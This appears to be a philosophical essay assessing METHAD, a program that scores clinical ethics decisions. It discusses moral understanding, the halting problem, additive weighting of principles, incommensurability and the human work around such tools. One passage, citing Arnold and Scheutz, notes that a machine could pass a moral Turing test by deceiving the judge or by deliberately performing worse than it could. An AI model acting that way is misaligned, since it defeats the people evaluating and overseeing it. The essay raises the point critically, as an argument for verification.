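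A program that copies ethicists' judgements well is good at predicting them, but predicting a judgement is different from making one. A pollster can predict an election to within a point without having an opinion about who ought to win. In *Computer programs for moral advice*, Lindblom and Gustavsson (2026) discuss another proposal, to train programs on people's moral preferences. They warn that users who confuse prediction with judgement will misinterpret a program's advice, and they would prefer to train programs on reasons.

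Predicting a judgement may sometimes be similar to making one. If committees respond to good reasons, a program that predicts their decisions in unfamiliar cases probably has to respond to many of the same facts. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues suggest that a program could also combine the verdicts of many committees to avoid the failings of any one of them. If five committees are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them will be right about 94% of the time. But if all five make mistakes on the same cases, the majority will be right only 80% of the time. For example, if they all underestimate how good life with a disability can be, adding more committees like them will not help.

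Many different rules could also match the ethicists' answers on a small number of cases. If each of the twenty entries on METHAD's form had only two possible answers, there would be 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways to fill in the form. Sixty-nine cases cover at most 69 of these, so a rule could match every label and still give any answer on at least 1,048,507 others.

METHAD's design rules out most of these rules, because a small map with links chosen by ethicists can produce only some patterns of answers. Its success on held-out cases rules out more. Some of the remaining rules still differ in important ways. "Do what the capable patient wants" and "do what is medically best" give the same verdict whenever capable patients want what is medically best. METHAD's early mistakes about capable patients who refused treatment came from this overlap.

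Comparing the ten models that the team trained on each set of cases could have helped answer this question. The article averages their scores but does not report whether the models had similar weights. If one model relied mainly on autonomy and another on medical benefit, they could have had the same score for different reasons.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

If the patient had a poor outlook in every training case where ethicists respected a refusal, a program could learn to respect refusals only when the outlook is poor. It would be right about a dying man who refuses dialysis, but for the wrong reason, and the mistake would show only when a healthy young woman refused a transfusion.

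In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), the philosopher Alison Hills distinguishes knowing that an act is wrong from understanding why it is wrong. In her example, Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat. A trustworthy friend tells her that it is wrong, and Eleanor believes her without further thought. If the friend is right, Eleanor may know that eating meat is wrong. But she does not understand why, so she would have little basis for judging whether wearing leather is wrong too.

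According to Hills, understanding why consists largely of abilities. Someone who understands why the surgeon should operate on the man with the infected leg can follow another person's explanation and give one in her own words. She can draw the conclusion from the reasons and supply the reasons when given only the conclusion. She can also do both in a similar case with slightly different facts. Hills thinks these abilities matter because people need them to justify themselves to others and to do the right thing for the right reasons.

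METHAD has at most some of these abilities. It can go from the facts to a verdict, and the held-out cases test whether it can do so when the facts are new. It cannot start from a verdict and find the reasons for it, and it cannot follow an explanation. Whether it can give one depends on how much an explanation has to contain. In *Clinicians Are Turning to AI Tools for Help with Ethical Decisions*, the bioethicist Craig Klugman says of what is evidently METHAD that it could not explain its reasoning but showed users which principles were involved. Suppose the surgeon learns that the autonomy node has settled at 0.4. She can see that autonomy counted for less than it might have, but the number will not help her explain to the daughter why a feverish man's refusal should count for less.

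### Does an adviser need to understand?

A defender of METHAD can accept all of this and answer that an adviser has to be reliable but need not understand anything. Pharmacists don't ask whether the software that warns them about dangerous drug combinations understands poisoning. Human advisers can also pass on what they do not understand. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey describes a creationist schoolteacher who teaches the theory of evolution accurately, so that her pupils come to know things she does not believe.

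This is a serious defence of using such programs. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues accept that a program which merely copied ethics committees could improve decisions when there is no time or money to consult one. If METHAD reliably matched good committees, a doctor on a night shift might do better to follow it than her own judgement, just as Eleanor may do well to trust her friend.

But the defence works only if the program is reliable, and it is hard to find out whether a moral adviser is. If the pharmacist's software misses a dangerous combination, patients fall ill whatever pharmacists believe, but when METHAD disagrees with ethicists, the obvious way to check which is right is to ask more ethicists. Klugman asks what to do about the 25% of cases in which the program and the ethicists disagree, and a doctor who has only the program's verdict cannot tell whether her patient's case is one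 of them.

Meier and colleagues partly answer this by saying that users can take extra care when METHAD's output is near the middle of its scale. If the labels for capable patients who refused treatment were 0, METHAD's early outputs for them were fairly near the middle, and a cautious doctor would have hesitated over most of these cases. That would make METHAD a more useful adviser, but it would not show that METHAD had reasoned about the refusals.

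The team replied to its critics in October 2022. The abstract of the reply, *Clinical Ethics – To Compute, or Not to Compute?* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022), divides the commentaries into criticisms of how the team developed METHAD and doubts about whether anyone should use such systems. The objection that agreement does not show reasoning fits neither group very well. It would still stand if the team corrected every fault in METHAD's development and a hospital had excellent grounds for using it.

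### Judging people by their answers

A more direct reply is that we also judge people's moral reasoning by their answers. Nobody can observe another person's reasoning, and ethics consultants earn their reputations largely by giving advice that others think is good. Benzinger and colleagues treat human ethics support as the standard for programs to meet, but note that researchers still disagree about how to measure its quality. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues also cite psychological research showing that people cannot always identify the principles behind their own moral intuitions. They think a program like METHAD could help, because a committee that disagreed with the weight the program gave to beneficence would have to say why.

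The reply is right that we infer reasoning in other people, but we seldom infer it from verdicts alone. A hospital interviewing an ethics consultant would ask him why he would operate and what would change his mind. How someone came by the answers also matters. If a student gets full marks in an ethics exam, her teacher will usually conclude that she can reason about ethics, unless the teacher learns that she had seen the answer sheet. Training adjusted METHAD's weights until its outputs came close to the answers. We would therefore expect some agreement whether or not the program had acquired any ability to reason.

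People can also notice that their own conclusion is terrible. In the Relias Media article, Klugman imagines an ethicist who plans to save her hospital money by refusing to treat diabetic patients who have heart or kidney disease. She could reconsider after seeing how many of them would die. Klugman says that AI cannot check itself in this way. That is true of METHAD, which stops processing a case once its values settle, but may not be true of every program.

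In *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (2000), Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser considered comparing machines with people through a moral Turing test. In Alan Turing's original test of machine intelligence, a judge converses with a person and a machine without knowing which is which, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell them apart. The moral version would restrict the conversation to morality. Allen, Varner and Zinser saw that the result would depend heavily on how well the machine could talk about its judgements, so they considered giving the judge descriptions of what the person and the machine had done instead. But then a machine might fail because it behaved noticeably better than people do.

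To avoid this, they suggested asking the judge which of the two had acted less morally. The machine would pass if the judge chose it no more often than they chose the person. They were not satisfied with this version either, because a machine could pass overall while sometimes acting worse than the person, and because ordinary human behaviour may be too low a standard for a machine.

In *Against the Moral Turing Test* (2016), Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz argue that the whole approach is wrong because it rewards imitation. A machine could pass by deceiving the judge, or by giving acceptable answers based on inadequate reasoning. It could also pass while behaving less well than it could, since it only has to match a person. They propose verification instead. Designers should build systems whose reasoning other people can inspect, and show that this reasoning reliably determines what the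 system will do.

METHAD's evaluation has the same weakness as a moral Turing test and is less demanding, because it compares only verdicts and nobody can ask the program a follow-up question. Verification suits METHAD better, because its map is small enough to read and an engineer could confirm that it computes exactly what its weights specify. That check would not show whether the weights are right.

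### Not shown, or shown to be impossible?

If the reconstructed argument succeeds, METHAD's results do not settle whether a program can reason about moral conflict, so "disproof" is too strong a word for what the argument establishes.

Some of METHAD's limits do follow from its design. It will never suggest an option of its own, such as trying antibiotics first, however many cases the team adds. That limit concerns one program, but other critics, quoted by Benzinger and colleagues, make broader claims. Sauerbrei, Hallowell and Kerasidou think ethical deliberation is "unlikely to be successfully reduced to a set of equations". Barwise and Pickering say that automating ethical decisions with AI is "currently neither feasible nor ethical". By saying "unlikely" and "currently", these critics leave open the possibility that a future program could succeed.

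Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, leaves no such room for machines that learn their moral principles from data. His argument rests on the halting problem, which Turing's 1936 work showed to be unsolvable. Some programs finish and give an answer, while others run forever, and no checker can correctly predict which will happen for every program and input. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that ran the checker on itself, then ran forever if the checker predicted it would stop and stopped if the checker predicted it would run forever, so the checker would be wrong about that program either way.

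Passamonti represents a moral question as a task in which a machine must determine whether an action has some moral property, such as being permissible, and is consistent with all the machine's earlier commitments. He imagines a drone that has learned to destroy military targets, minimise collateral damage and respect international law. The drone has locked on to an air base when civilians gather next to the aircraft, and it must work out whether to abort. While it calculates, it keeps flying towards the target. If the calculation never ends, the drone will kill the civilians without having decided whether to abort.

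To rule this out, Passamonti says, we would need a "Moral Checking Machine" that could determine in advance whether the drone will reach a decision. The halting problem means we cannot build one, so there is no guarantee that the drone will always decide. Since he thinks a moral agent must be able to decide in all circumstances and in time, he concludes that the drone is not a moral agent.

The argument overstates Turing's result. No checker works for every program, but engineers can and often do prove that a particular program always stops. METHAD has 54 links, so each update takes at most 54 multiplications. If its programmers limit it to 1,000 updates, it will stop after at most 54,000 multiplications, whatever the surgeon enters. Passamonti stresses that nobody can read what a machine has learned from data. That can make its answer hard to predict, but it doesn't necessarily affect how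 long the answer takes, since an ordinary neural network of fixed size does the same number of calculations for every input. The drone's designers could also add a timer that aborts the strike if the calculation takes too long.

Passamonti might object that a drone stopped by a timer has not made a moral decision. That may be true, but Turing's theorem has no bearing on what counts as deciding. Passamonti also says that a human operator would always decide on something, even if only to carry on, but real operators can panic, or argue with a superior until it is too late. A requirement that moral agents never fail to decide is therefore too strict for people, and may leave no moral agents at all.

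Even if the argument worked, it would concern only whether a machine reaches a verdict, and a program that always prints "operate" does that. A guarantee that a machine will act rightly would be much more useful. Engineers can prove that a particular program has a particular property, and the verification that Arnold and Scheutz propose depends on such proofs. Rice's theorem, from 1953, doesn't rule them out, because it too is about all programs at once. It implies that no checker can determine for every program whether its answers have some property that only some programs' answers have. So even if philosophers defined right action precisely, no checker could test every program for it.

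A proof of concept does not need to guarantee that a system will act rightly, and Passamonti accepts that the drone may be able to compute some of its decisions. Surgeons and ethics committees cannot offer that guarantee either. A hospital deciding whether to rely on a program would need to know how often it makes mistakes, how serious they are, and whether somebody is likely to notice them before the operation.

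## Does adding up weighted principles resolve a conflict between them?

METHAD handles a conflict between principles by multiplying numbers by weights and adding up the results. People who talk about weighing reasons don't usually mean arithmetic. Berker (2007), in *Particular Reasons*, gives the example of Andy, who is choosing between two apartments. Andy lists the pros and cons of each, decides how much each item matters, and judges which apartment they favor overall. He can do this without using numbers. Berker calls a way of combining reasons "additive" only if someone could calculate the verdict by adding up the weights of the reasons for each act, subtracting the weights of the reasons against it, and comparing the totals. A utilitarian who counts units of pleasure and pain combines reasons this way. In medical ethics, simple addition fails even in a very small example.

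### Two patients who refuse

Suppose a program scores a treatment with the formula

S = B − rR

Here B is the medical benefit, from 0 to 1. R is 1 if the patient refuses and 0 if not, and r is a fixed weight on refusal. The program recommends treatment if S is above 0. (All the numbers are invented.)

A Jehovah's Witness who understands her situation refuses a transfusion that would save her life, so B and R are both 1. The program can respect her refusal only if r is at least 1. If r is 1.2, she scores −0.2 and the program withholds the transfusion. But a delirious man with no capacity who pushes the same transfusion away also scores −0.2, so the program would let him die. If r is 0.8, both patients score 0.2 and the program would treat both. They get the same score whatever the value of r, so the program cannot respect her refusal and also treat him.

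The obvious remedy is to subtract something for capacity, C, which also runs from 0 to 1:

S = B − rR − cC

When r and c are both 0.6, the Witness scores −0.2 and the delirious man 0.4, as they should. But a capable woman who has agreed to a treatment with a benefit of 0.5 scores −0.1, so the program advises against a treatment that she wants and that would help her, only because she is able to decide for herself.

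Adjusting the weights corrects some recommendations but makes others wrong. To protect every capable patient who refuses, r and c must add up to at least 1, so one of them must be at least 0.5. If c is that high, the program does not recommend moderately useful treatments that capable patients have agreed to, and if r is that high, it does not recommend such treatments for patients without capacity who resist. A fixed bonus for treating would help both groups, but the program would then recommend useless treatment for anyone without capacity who had not refused.

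Multiplying refusal by capacity works better:

S = B − rRC

| Patient | B | R | C | B − 1.2R | B − 0.6R − 0.6C | B − 1.2RC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable, refuses a life-saving transfusion | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| No capacity, refuses the same transfusion | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Capable, agrees to a moderately useful treatment | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.5 |

Only the last formula gives the right verdict for all three patients. But it also means that the more good a treatment would do, the more capacity a patient needs in order to refuse it, which its programmer may not have intended. If the man with the infected leg is moderately capable (2/3), he scores 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and the program recommends amputating. If the operation offered half the benefit, he would score −0.3, and the program would recommend respecting his refusal. Some ethicists defend a rule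 of this kind and others object that it lets doctors overrule people exactly when most is at stake, so anyone who uses the formula is taking a side in that dispute.

### The additive fallacy

Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, named the mistake of assuming that moral factors simply add up. As Brown (2020) explains in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, Kagan was criticizing a common style of argument in moral philosophy. James Rachels, for example, wanted to show that killing is no worse in itself than letting die. He imagined one man who drowns his innocent cousin and another who sets out to do the same, finds his cousin already drowning, and stands by. The second man seems no better than the first. Rachels concluded that the distinction between killing and letting die doesn't matter morally in euthanasia either.

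The same style of argument could show that refusals never matter. Suppose two patients without capacity differ only in that one refuses treatment, and doctors ought to treat both. The refusal makes no difference there, so by Rachels's reasoning it makes none for the Jehovah's Witness. This reasoning fails under the formula with the product, where a refusal lowers a fully capable patient's score by 1.2 but doesn't change the score of a patient with no capacity, so its effect in one case is a poor guide to its effect in another.

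METHAD's altered copies of training cases form pairs of this kind. Using them is not fallacious as long as nobody draws conclusions that the pair doesn't support. A pair that shows how much capacity matters when a patient refuses may not show whether it matters when the patient consents.

Brown thinks that philosophers have made too much of additivity, because a good deal depends on how one divides a situation into parts. On a view that goes back to Kant, it is better for a virtuous person to be happy than unhappy, but better for a vicious person to be unhappy. This seems to rule out adding the value of someone's happiness to the value of her character. Brown replies that the usual definition of adding is faulty. It requires that

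v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(Y)

where v is the value of a state of affairs. If Y is the same as X, then v(X) = 2v(X), so v(X) is 0, and nothing has any value at all. The definition counts whatever X and Y have in common twice. Brown's corrected version is

v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(not-X or Y)

The last part is what "X and Y" adds once X is given. This version is consistent with Kant's view, and Brown argues that it puts almost no limits on how good or bad whole situations can be.

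A programmer can use the same trick. If the form had a single entry for "refusal by a capable patient" instead of separate entries for refusal and capacity, the program could subtract 1.2 for it and get the right verdicts by plain addition. But the programmer has to know beforehand which facts to combine.

### Can a reason change sides?

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy offers a general account of why fixed weights fail. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, he defends the holism of reasons, the view that a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or may even count on the other side. If something looks red to you, you normally have reason to believe it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue. Likewise, breaking the law usually counts against an act,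 but may count in its favour if the point is to protest against the law.

Dancy separates reasons from the conditions that allow them to count, which he calls enablers. If you promised to do something, your promise is a reason to do it. The fact that you promised freely is not a further reason, but if someone had forced you, the promise might not count. Capacity plausibly works in the same way. The Witness's refusal is a reason not to give her blood, and her capacity allows the refusal to count. Capacity is not itself a reason against treating anybody, which is why subtracting it separately produced an odd result for the woman who had agreed to treatment.

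A patient's refusal might even count in favor of treatment. If a severely depressed man stops eating and refuses help, his refusal may be a sign that he is getting worse. The formula with the product cannot represent this, because multiplying the weight of a refusal by a number between 0 and 1 can reduce it to zero but cannot turn it into a reason for treatment. The programmer would need to add another term.

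Some philosophers resist such examples by describing the reasons more fully. *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013), a Harvard seminar handout, sets out a reply to Dancy in which the real reason is that you promised freely, and that always counts in favour of keeping your word. Similarly, one could say that a refusal made with capacity always counts against treatment, and that the depressed man's refusal is only evidence about his illness. Roger Crisp, in *Ethics without reasons?*, adds that Dancy's examples do not concern ultimate reasons, and that causing suffering to an animal, for instance, seems to count against an act in every case. A programmer does not have to settle this argument, because the program has to combine capacity with refusal in the same way whether capacity enables a reason or forms part of one.

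As Berker interprets them, Dancy and his allies also make the stronger claim that no finite formula, additive or otherwise, can take all the reasons in a case and determine which acts are right. If so, every program that scores actions will sometimes be wrong, because a program is a finite set of instructions. Berker objects that this claim and holism together leave the word "reason" without a clear meaning. He compares a reason to the pull of one particle on another. If that pull could change direction whenever a third particle moved, and no formula connected the separate pulls with a particle's actual acceleration, it would be hard to say what "pull" meant.

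Holism alone is no obstacle to programming. Lechler's *Particularists' Reasons for Action* gives a formula that adds the strengths of two reasons, except that it subtracts 500 if the first has a strength of exactly 10. Morality presumably doesn't work like that, but the example shows that a rule can be short without being additive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) reports that defenders of moral principles similarly argue that reasons may depend on context in ways that somebody could write down. Dancy answers that any such principles would be "cosmic accidents". Even if he is right, a hospital could use such a formula if it had grounds to think that it would keep working.

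Finding the formula is harder. Although the Harvard handout says it is difficult to think of more than three or four enablers for any of Dancy's examples, a programmer doesn't know in advance which of METHAD's twenty entries affect one another. Twenty entries make 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three. Most of these combinations probably don't matter, but 69 cases are too few to find out which ones do.

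METHAD would still be open to objection if Dancy were wrong. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his book *Ethics without Principles* calls it a truism, accepted on both sides, that people should not reach moral decisions "algorithmically". Ross, for example, believed in general duties but offered no formula for weighing them.

### What the S-shaped curve can do

A fuzzy cognitive map like METHAD adds weighted factors and never multiplies one by another. But it passes each sum through an S-shaped curve, so one factor can have more effect when another is present, which can partly reproduce the effect of multiplying them.

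The small map described earlier could be given a node for "capable refusal", using the same curve. Capacity and refusal each feed into this node with a weight of 0.4. The node settles at 0.05 with neither present, 0.35 with only one, and 0.86 with both. A refusal therefore raises the node by about 0.3 if the patient has no capacity, and by about 0.5 if she is fully capable. If the node were a true product of capacity and refusal, a refusal would raise it by 0 in the first case and by 1 in the second.

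If this node is linked to the recommendation with a weight of −1, and beneficence is linked to the recommendation with a weight of +1, the map settles at 0.64 for a patient without capacity who refuses a life-saving treatment and 0.08 for a capable patient who refuses it. Both verdicts are right. But for a treatment with a benefit of 0.7, the map settles at 0.37 for a capable patient who has agreed. Because 0.37 is below 0.5, the map recommends against treating her, although it recommends treating a patient without capacity who has not refused (0.79). This happens because capacity alone partly switches on the node for capable refusal, which produces the same error as the sum that subtracted capacity separately.

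A steeper curve would reduce this leak. If the 6 in the curve's formula were 20, one factor alone would raise the node only to 0.12. But the node would then reach 0.97 for a moderately capable patient who refuses, nearly as high as for a fully capable one, so the form's top two degrees of capacity would have almost the same effect on the map.

Adding nodes would also help, since a network with enough S-shaped nodes has been proved able to approximate any continuous function, including a product, as closely as one likes. But nodes added only to improve the fit might not represent anything an ethicist could recognise, and setting their weights would require more training cases. A more flexible map could still have made METHAD's early mistakes about capable patients who refused, because those mistakes came from the training cases.

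### Values without a common scale

Adding also assumes a common unit. METHAD expresses everything as a number between 0 and 1, but house prices and temperatures could be rescaled the same way, and adding them would still make no sense. Brown notes that sums of values are meaningful only on a ratio scale, which has a real zero and on which one thing can be twice as good as another. He accepts that philosophers may dispute whether value has such a scale.

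If the scale exists, the weights are exchange rates. When r is 1.2, overriding a fully capable refusal is as bad as losing 1.2 times the greatest medical benefit on the form. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that some values have no exchange rate. He called two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good.

This is different from a tie. Suppose the surgeon cannot say whether amputating is better or worse than honouring the man's refusal, and then learns of a slightly more comfortable artificial leg. If the two options had been exactly equal, the better leg would settle the matter in favour of amputating, but she may well be as torn as before. Ruth Chang thinks that such options can still be comparable because they are "on a par", a fourth possibility besides better, worse and equal. A sceptic would say that one option is better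 all along and the surgeon doesn't know which. The dispute continues, but a program that gives each option a number is built on the sceptic's view, because one number is always greater than, less than or equal to another.

Even people who believe in a common scale should be wary of a score of 0.5. Suppose a program subtracts the reasons against a treatment from the reasons for it, and reports a difference of zero as 0.5. It could give that score to three very different patients:

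- a man with a mild rash who slightly dislikes the cream that would slightly help (0.1 − 0.1);
- an unconscious stranger about whom the doctor knows nothing, so that she has entered the middle value everywhere (0.5 − 0.5);
- the man with the infected leg, if the reasons for and against amputating are both very strong (0.9 − 0.9).

The man with the rash can choose whichever option he likes. The stranger's doctor should keep him alive while finding out more. The surgeon may be facing a genuine dilemma, and may owe her patient an apology whatever she does. A doctor who saw only the 0.5 could not tell which of these situations she was in.

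A better program could print the totals for and against, with an uncertainty range for each. That would distinguish the three patients, but it would not distinguish a genuine dilemma from a tie between weighty options. Sophie and the swimmer who can reach only one of two drowning people both have equally strong reasons on each side, yet many philosophers think that only Sophie does wrong whatever she chooses. The programmer could add a "wrong either way" label, but somebody would have to decide when it applies.

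### Different principles

Perhaps METHAD adds up the wrong things. Coin and Dubljević propose the Agent-Deed-Consequence model, which draws on virtue ethics, duty-based ethics and consequentialism. It scores the person acting, the act and the result separately, each from −2 to +2. The model predicts that people will approve if all three scores are positive and disapprove if all three are negative.

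A separate score for the deed would be an improvement because it would record that cutting off a man's leg against his will is a grave act, however well he recovers. But the surgeon faces a dilemma because the deed scores badly and the consequence scores well. In their commentary on METHAD, Coin and Dubljević give no formula for such mixed cases. They assume that AI would at first make decisions only when all three evaluations agree, which would leave this decision to the surgeon.

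They plan to study mixed cases further by putting scenarios to large groups of people. In one scenario, a rescue robot in a collapsed building amputates a trapped person's leg without consent, and in another it asks first. The responses could show how judgements about the deed and the result affect one another, but would not show whether people combine those judgements correctly.

Coin and Dubljević score missing information about the agent as 0, so a program that added the scores would treat an unknown agent like a morally neutral one. Also, one of their sample questions about agents is whether a particular person is "more worthy of saving", which doctors ordinarily try not to ask.

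METHAD's developers left justice out to avoid taking sides on health policy. Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Justice*, call this a missed opportunity and say that any algorithm of this kind that omits justice is unethical. They argue that social and political circumstances are closely connected to the other facts behind an ethical decision, as unequal access to intensive care and vaccines showed during the pandemic.

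They are right that leaving a principle out is not neutral, since it has the same effect as giving the principle a weight of zero. But adding a fourth node would not be enough. Suppose two patients need the last intensive-care bed, and METHAD scores them at 0.8 and 0.7. It recommends treating both. To allocate the bed fairly, a program has to compare the two patients, and someone has to define fairness for it. Giving the bed to the patient with the higher score would favour whoever stands to gain most, which could count against disabled people if the form rates their quality of life as low.

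Programs can compare patients. For example, Conitzer's *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?* (2023) describes kidney exchanges, where AI already helps match donors with recipients. Rahimzadeh and colleagues themselves work on software that helps committees decide who may use genetic data, and they value it partly because every applicant goes through the same review. METHAD is fair in that way too, because two patients with the same entries get the same recommendation, but it lacks the kind of fairness needed to decide who gets the last bed.

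### What a better formula could fix

The best defence of scoring is that doctors already weigh principles against one another, usually without saying how much each one counts. Colleagues might take years to notice that a surgeon routinely gave too little weight to refusals, but if a program used a weight of 0.8, anyone could calculate by hand that it would give a capable Jehovah's Witness a transfusion against her will. Conitzer similarly argues that people can audit an AI system by testing it on many inputs, and that nobody can bribe it. He also concedes that moral reasoning, unlike logic and probability, has no widely accepted mathematical framework, and he thinks it is unlikely to get one soon.

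Reading a map's weights is less informative when factors interact. In the map with the node for capable refusal, the weight on refusal is always 0.4, but a refusal has more effect on the recommendation for a capable patient than for an incapable one. An ethicist could not learn this from the weight alone and would have to try the map on many combinations of entries, as Conitzer suggests.

METHAD and its form omit justice, a fault that other designers could avoid. Kagan's objection applies to programs that add up separate factors, and designers can answer it by multiplying the right factors instead. Holism calls for richer formulas, but only the stronger claim that no finite formula exists would rule formulas out, and nobody has established that claim. Incommensurability is a harder problem, because any program that reduces a case to one number has to set an exchange rate between the man's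 life and his wishes, and it cannot distinguish a tie from a genuine dilemma. A program could keep the two scores separate, but it would then only describe the conflict and leave the surgeon to resolve it.

Allowing more complex formulas also gives a programmer more rules to choose from. "Follow the refusal of anyone whose capacity is at least one half" gives the same answers as the product formula for the Jehovah's Witness and the delirious man. But if the man with the infected leg is moderately capable, the product formula recommends amputating and the threshold rule does not. Both are easy to program, but to choose between them, someone has to answer the surgeon's question of how much a refusal should count when the patient only partly understands it.

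## How much of the moral work do people do before and after the algorithm runs?

If a hospital used METHAD, its staff would still do most of the work of settling an ethical problem. In the case of the man with the infected leg, that work begins when the nurse suspects that his fever is causing him to refuse surgery. She could just write "declines surgery" in his notes, but she tells the surgeon.

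The surgeon then has to decide what to find out. She asks the daughter what the man is afraid of, and learns that his brother lost a leg and spent his last years in a nursing home. She asks the man to explain the operation back to her so she can judge how much he understands. She also has to judge how good his life would be with one leg. A junior doctor suggests trying antibiotics for twelve hours. The team compares this with operating tonight and with leaving him alone, and chooses the antibiotics. Somebody then has to explain the plan to the man and his daughter, listen to their objections, and make sure the night staff know when to ask him again.

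METHAD would take over little of this:

| Step | On the ward | METHAD's part |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a problem | The nurse doubts the refusal and speaks up | None |
| Deciding which facts matter | The surgeon asks about his fears and his family | Its designers fixed the entries in advance |
| Rating capacity and quality of life | The surgeon makes both judgements | None; it uses the ratings she enters |
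| Listing the options | The junior doctor thinks of antibiotics | None; it scores the treatment she enters |
| Weighing | The team compares the options | It calculates a score from 0 to 1 |
| Explaining | The surgeon gives her reasons | It can display the values of named factors |
| Gaining assent | The man, his daughter and the staff discuss the plan | None |

The surgeon could enter the antibiotics as a separate treatment and get a score for them, but only after the junior doctor had thought of them. Even then, the two scores might not show which treatment was better, because METHAD's training labels are about whether to give a treatment, not how it compares with another.

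A tool that does one step out of seven can still be useful. Accountants rely on calculators that do only the arithmetic, and weighing may be the hardest part of the surgeon's problem. But unlike an accountant entering figures, the surgeon has to make moral judgments to fill in METHAD's form.

### Moral judgements on the form

The entry for quality of life is only partly a measurement. A surgeon can find out how far people usually walk a year after losing a leg. But the surgeon also has to score how good such a life is, and two surgeons who agree on every medical fact can disagree about that.

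Suppose both surgeons use the formula B − 1.2RC, where R is the man's refusal and C is his capacity, and both rate him as moderately capable (2/3). Because he will die without the operation, they enter his expected quality of life afterwards as the benefit, B. His refusal takes 0.8 off the score, so the program recommends amputating only if B is above 0.8. One surgeon enters 0.9, and the program recommends operating. The other enters 0.7, and it recommends respecting his refusal. The recommendations differ only because the surgeons disagree about how good life with a disability is.

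A standard questionnaire would give both surgeons the same score, but whoever wrote it had to decide how much weight to give pain, mobility and independence. In a survey of the German public, *Public Attitudes Toward Ethics and Practices in End-of-Life Decision-Making for Neonates*, 70.4% of 2,116 respondents agreed that the most important factor for quality of life is how independently a person can live. A questionnaire based on that opinion would give a low score to a woman who needs help to wash and dress, even if she is content.

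Such ratings can decide whether a patient lives. *How do physicians perceive quality of life?* describes a survey of 78 French heads of department in obstetrics, neonatal medicine and paediatric neurology. They generally approached quality of life subjectively, yet nearly 90% of those who responded would consider withholding treatment if a patient's quality of life was compromised.

In the subtitle of *Wrongful Birth*, a commentary on METHAD, Sabatello (2022) objects to AI tools for moral decisions "in the Absence of Disability Ethics". One response would be to leave the rating to the patient. According to *Surrogate Wars*, an article on disputes over end-of-life care, the National Council on Disability, an American federal agency, argued in 2019 that when doctors consider a treatment futile, only the patient's own judgement of quality of life should matter. METHAD allows this to some extent,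 since doctor and patient can fill in the form together.

But asking the patient still leaves a judgment to make. The man dreads depending on other people, so he might rate life with one leg at 0.3 today. If he had the operation and adjusted to it, he might rate the same life at 0.9 a year later. Someone has to decide which rating should count before METHAD can run, because the rating is one of its inputs.

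Capacity raises a similar difficulty. The surgeon cannot determine from her observations of the man whether to tick "marginally capable" or "moderately capable". She has to decide which gaps in his understanding are serious enough to weaken his claim to be left alone.

If the surgeon requires more understanding before she rates a patient as capable because more is at stake, the program may count the stakes twice. Suppose the operation has a benefit of 0.7 and the man is moderately capable, judged only on what he understands. The formula gives −0.1, so the program advises against operating. If she lowers his rating to "marginally capable" because his life is in danger, the formula gives 0.3 and the program recommends amputating, even though the 0.7 already accounts for that danger.

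The form could define each box more clearly, by what a patient can do, such as repeat the risks or compare two options. Surgeons would then fill it in more consistently, but whoever wrote the definitions would have made the moral judgement for them.

### What an ethics consultation is for

Byrnes and Robinson (2025), in *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations*, describe what clinical ethicists do besides giving advice. The ethicists help staff turn a feeling that something is wrong into a definite question, point out the moral drawbacks of each option, compare the case with clearer ones, and answer new questions as other staff take over the patient's care.

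One of the two met a case like this as a clinical ethicist. A seventeen-year-old who had had HIV since birth came into hospital for something minor, grew tired of constant medical procedures and began refusing his antiretroviral drugs. He understood his illness well. Both his refusal and the thought of forcing the drugs on him distressed the nurses. The ethicist agreed that staff may sometimes override a distressed patient, especially one who needs only a single dose. But this patient would need his drugs twice a day indefinitely, so he could get the long-term benefit only if he cooperated. The nurses could give this reason to his family and their colleagues.

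METHAD's form has entries for how much good a treatment could do and how likely that is. A nurse who had already realised that the treatment would fail without the boy's cooperation could enter a low likelihood, and METHAD might then advise against forcing him. But the nurses needed help to realise this. A nurse who hadn't would probably have entered the usual benefit of antiretrovirals, which is very large.

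Some ethics committees and consultants recommend a course of action, but in moral case deliberation the facilitator gives no advice about the case. *Critical dialogue method of ethics consultation* (Delany, Feldman and colleagues, 2024) describes ethicists guiding clinicians, and sometimes patients and families, in thinking through what they could justify doing. METHAD could replace at most the recommendation.

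Staff often want a recommendation, because they ask for help when they don't know what to do. A consultation that left them better informed but still unsure what to do would have failed them. But the nurses also needed to understand the advice, because they had to face the boy's family. In a good consultation, as Byrnes and Robinson describe it, the clinician explains the medical situation, the ethicist explains what is morally important about it, and they reach a shared decision.

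Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, gives a deeper reason for involving the people concerned. Drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, he argues that an ethical dilemma is a problem for a particular person, not just for anyone in a similar situation. On this view, the surgeon cannot hand over her problem when she hands over the form, because she is the one who will have overridden this man's refusal or let him die. The same applies if she consults a human, so any adviser could help her think but could not settle the matter for her.

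### Do visible weights explain a verdict?

The case for METHAD as an aid rests largely on people being able to see its weights. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues accept that it cannot itself justify a decision to a patient, but think it could help doctors do so. When the right answer is unclear, a committee could use it to see that one set of weights favours stopping treatment and another favours continuing. Members would then know the source of any remaining disagreement.

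They also point out that people have limited attention and working memory, so someone reading a long case can lean one way while thinking about the pain and another while thinking about the chance of recovery. They suggest training a program on large numbers of ordinary people's judgements about simple cases, so that it could combine many considerations at once in a complicated one. This program would differ from METHAD, which was trained on ethicists' answers to a few dozen clinical cases.

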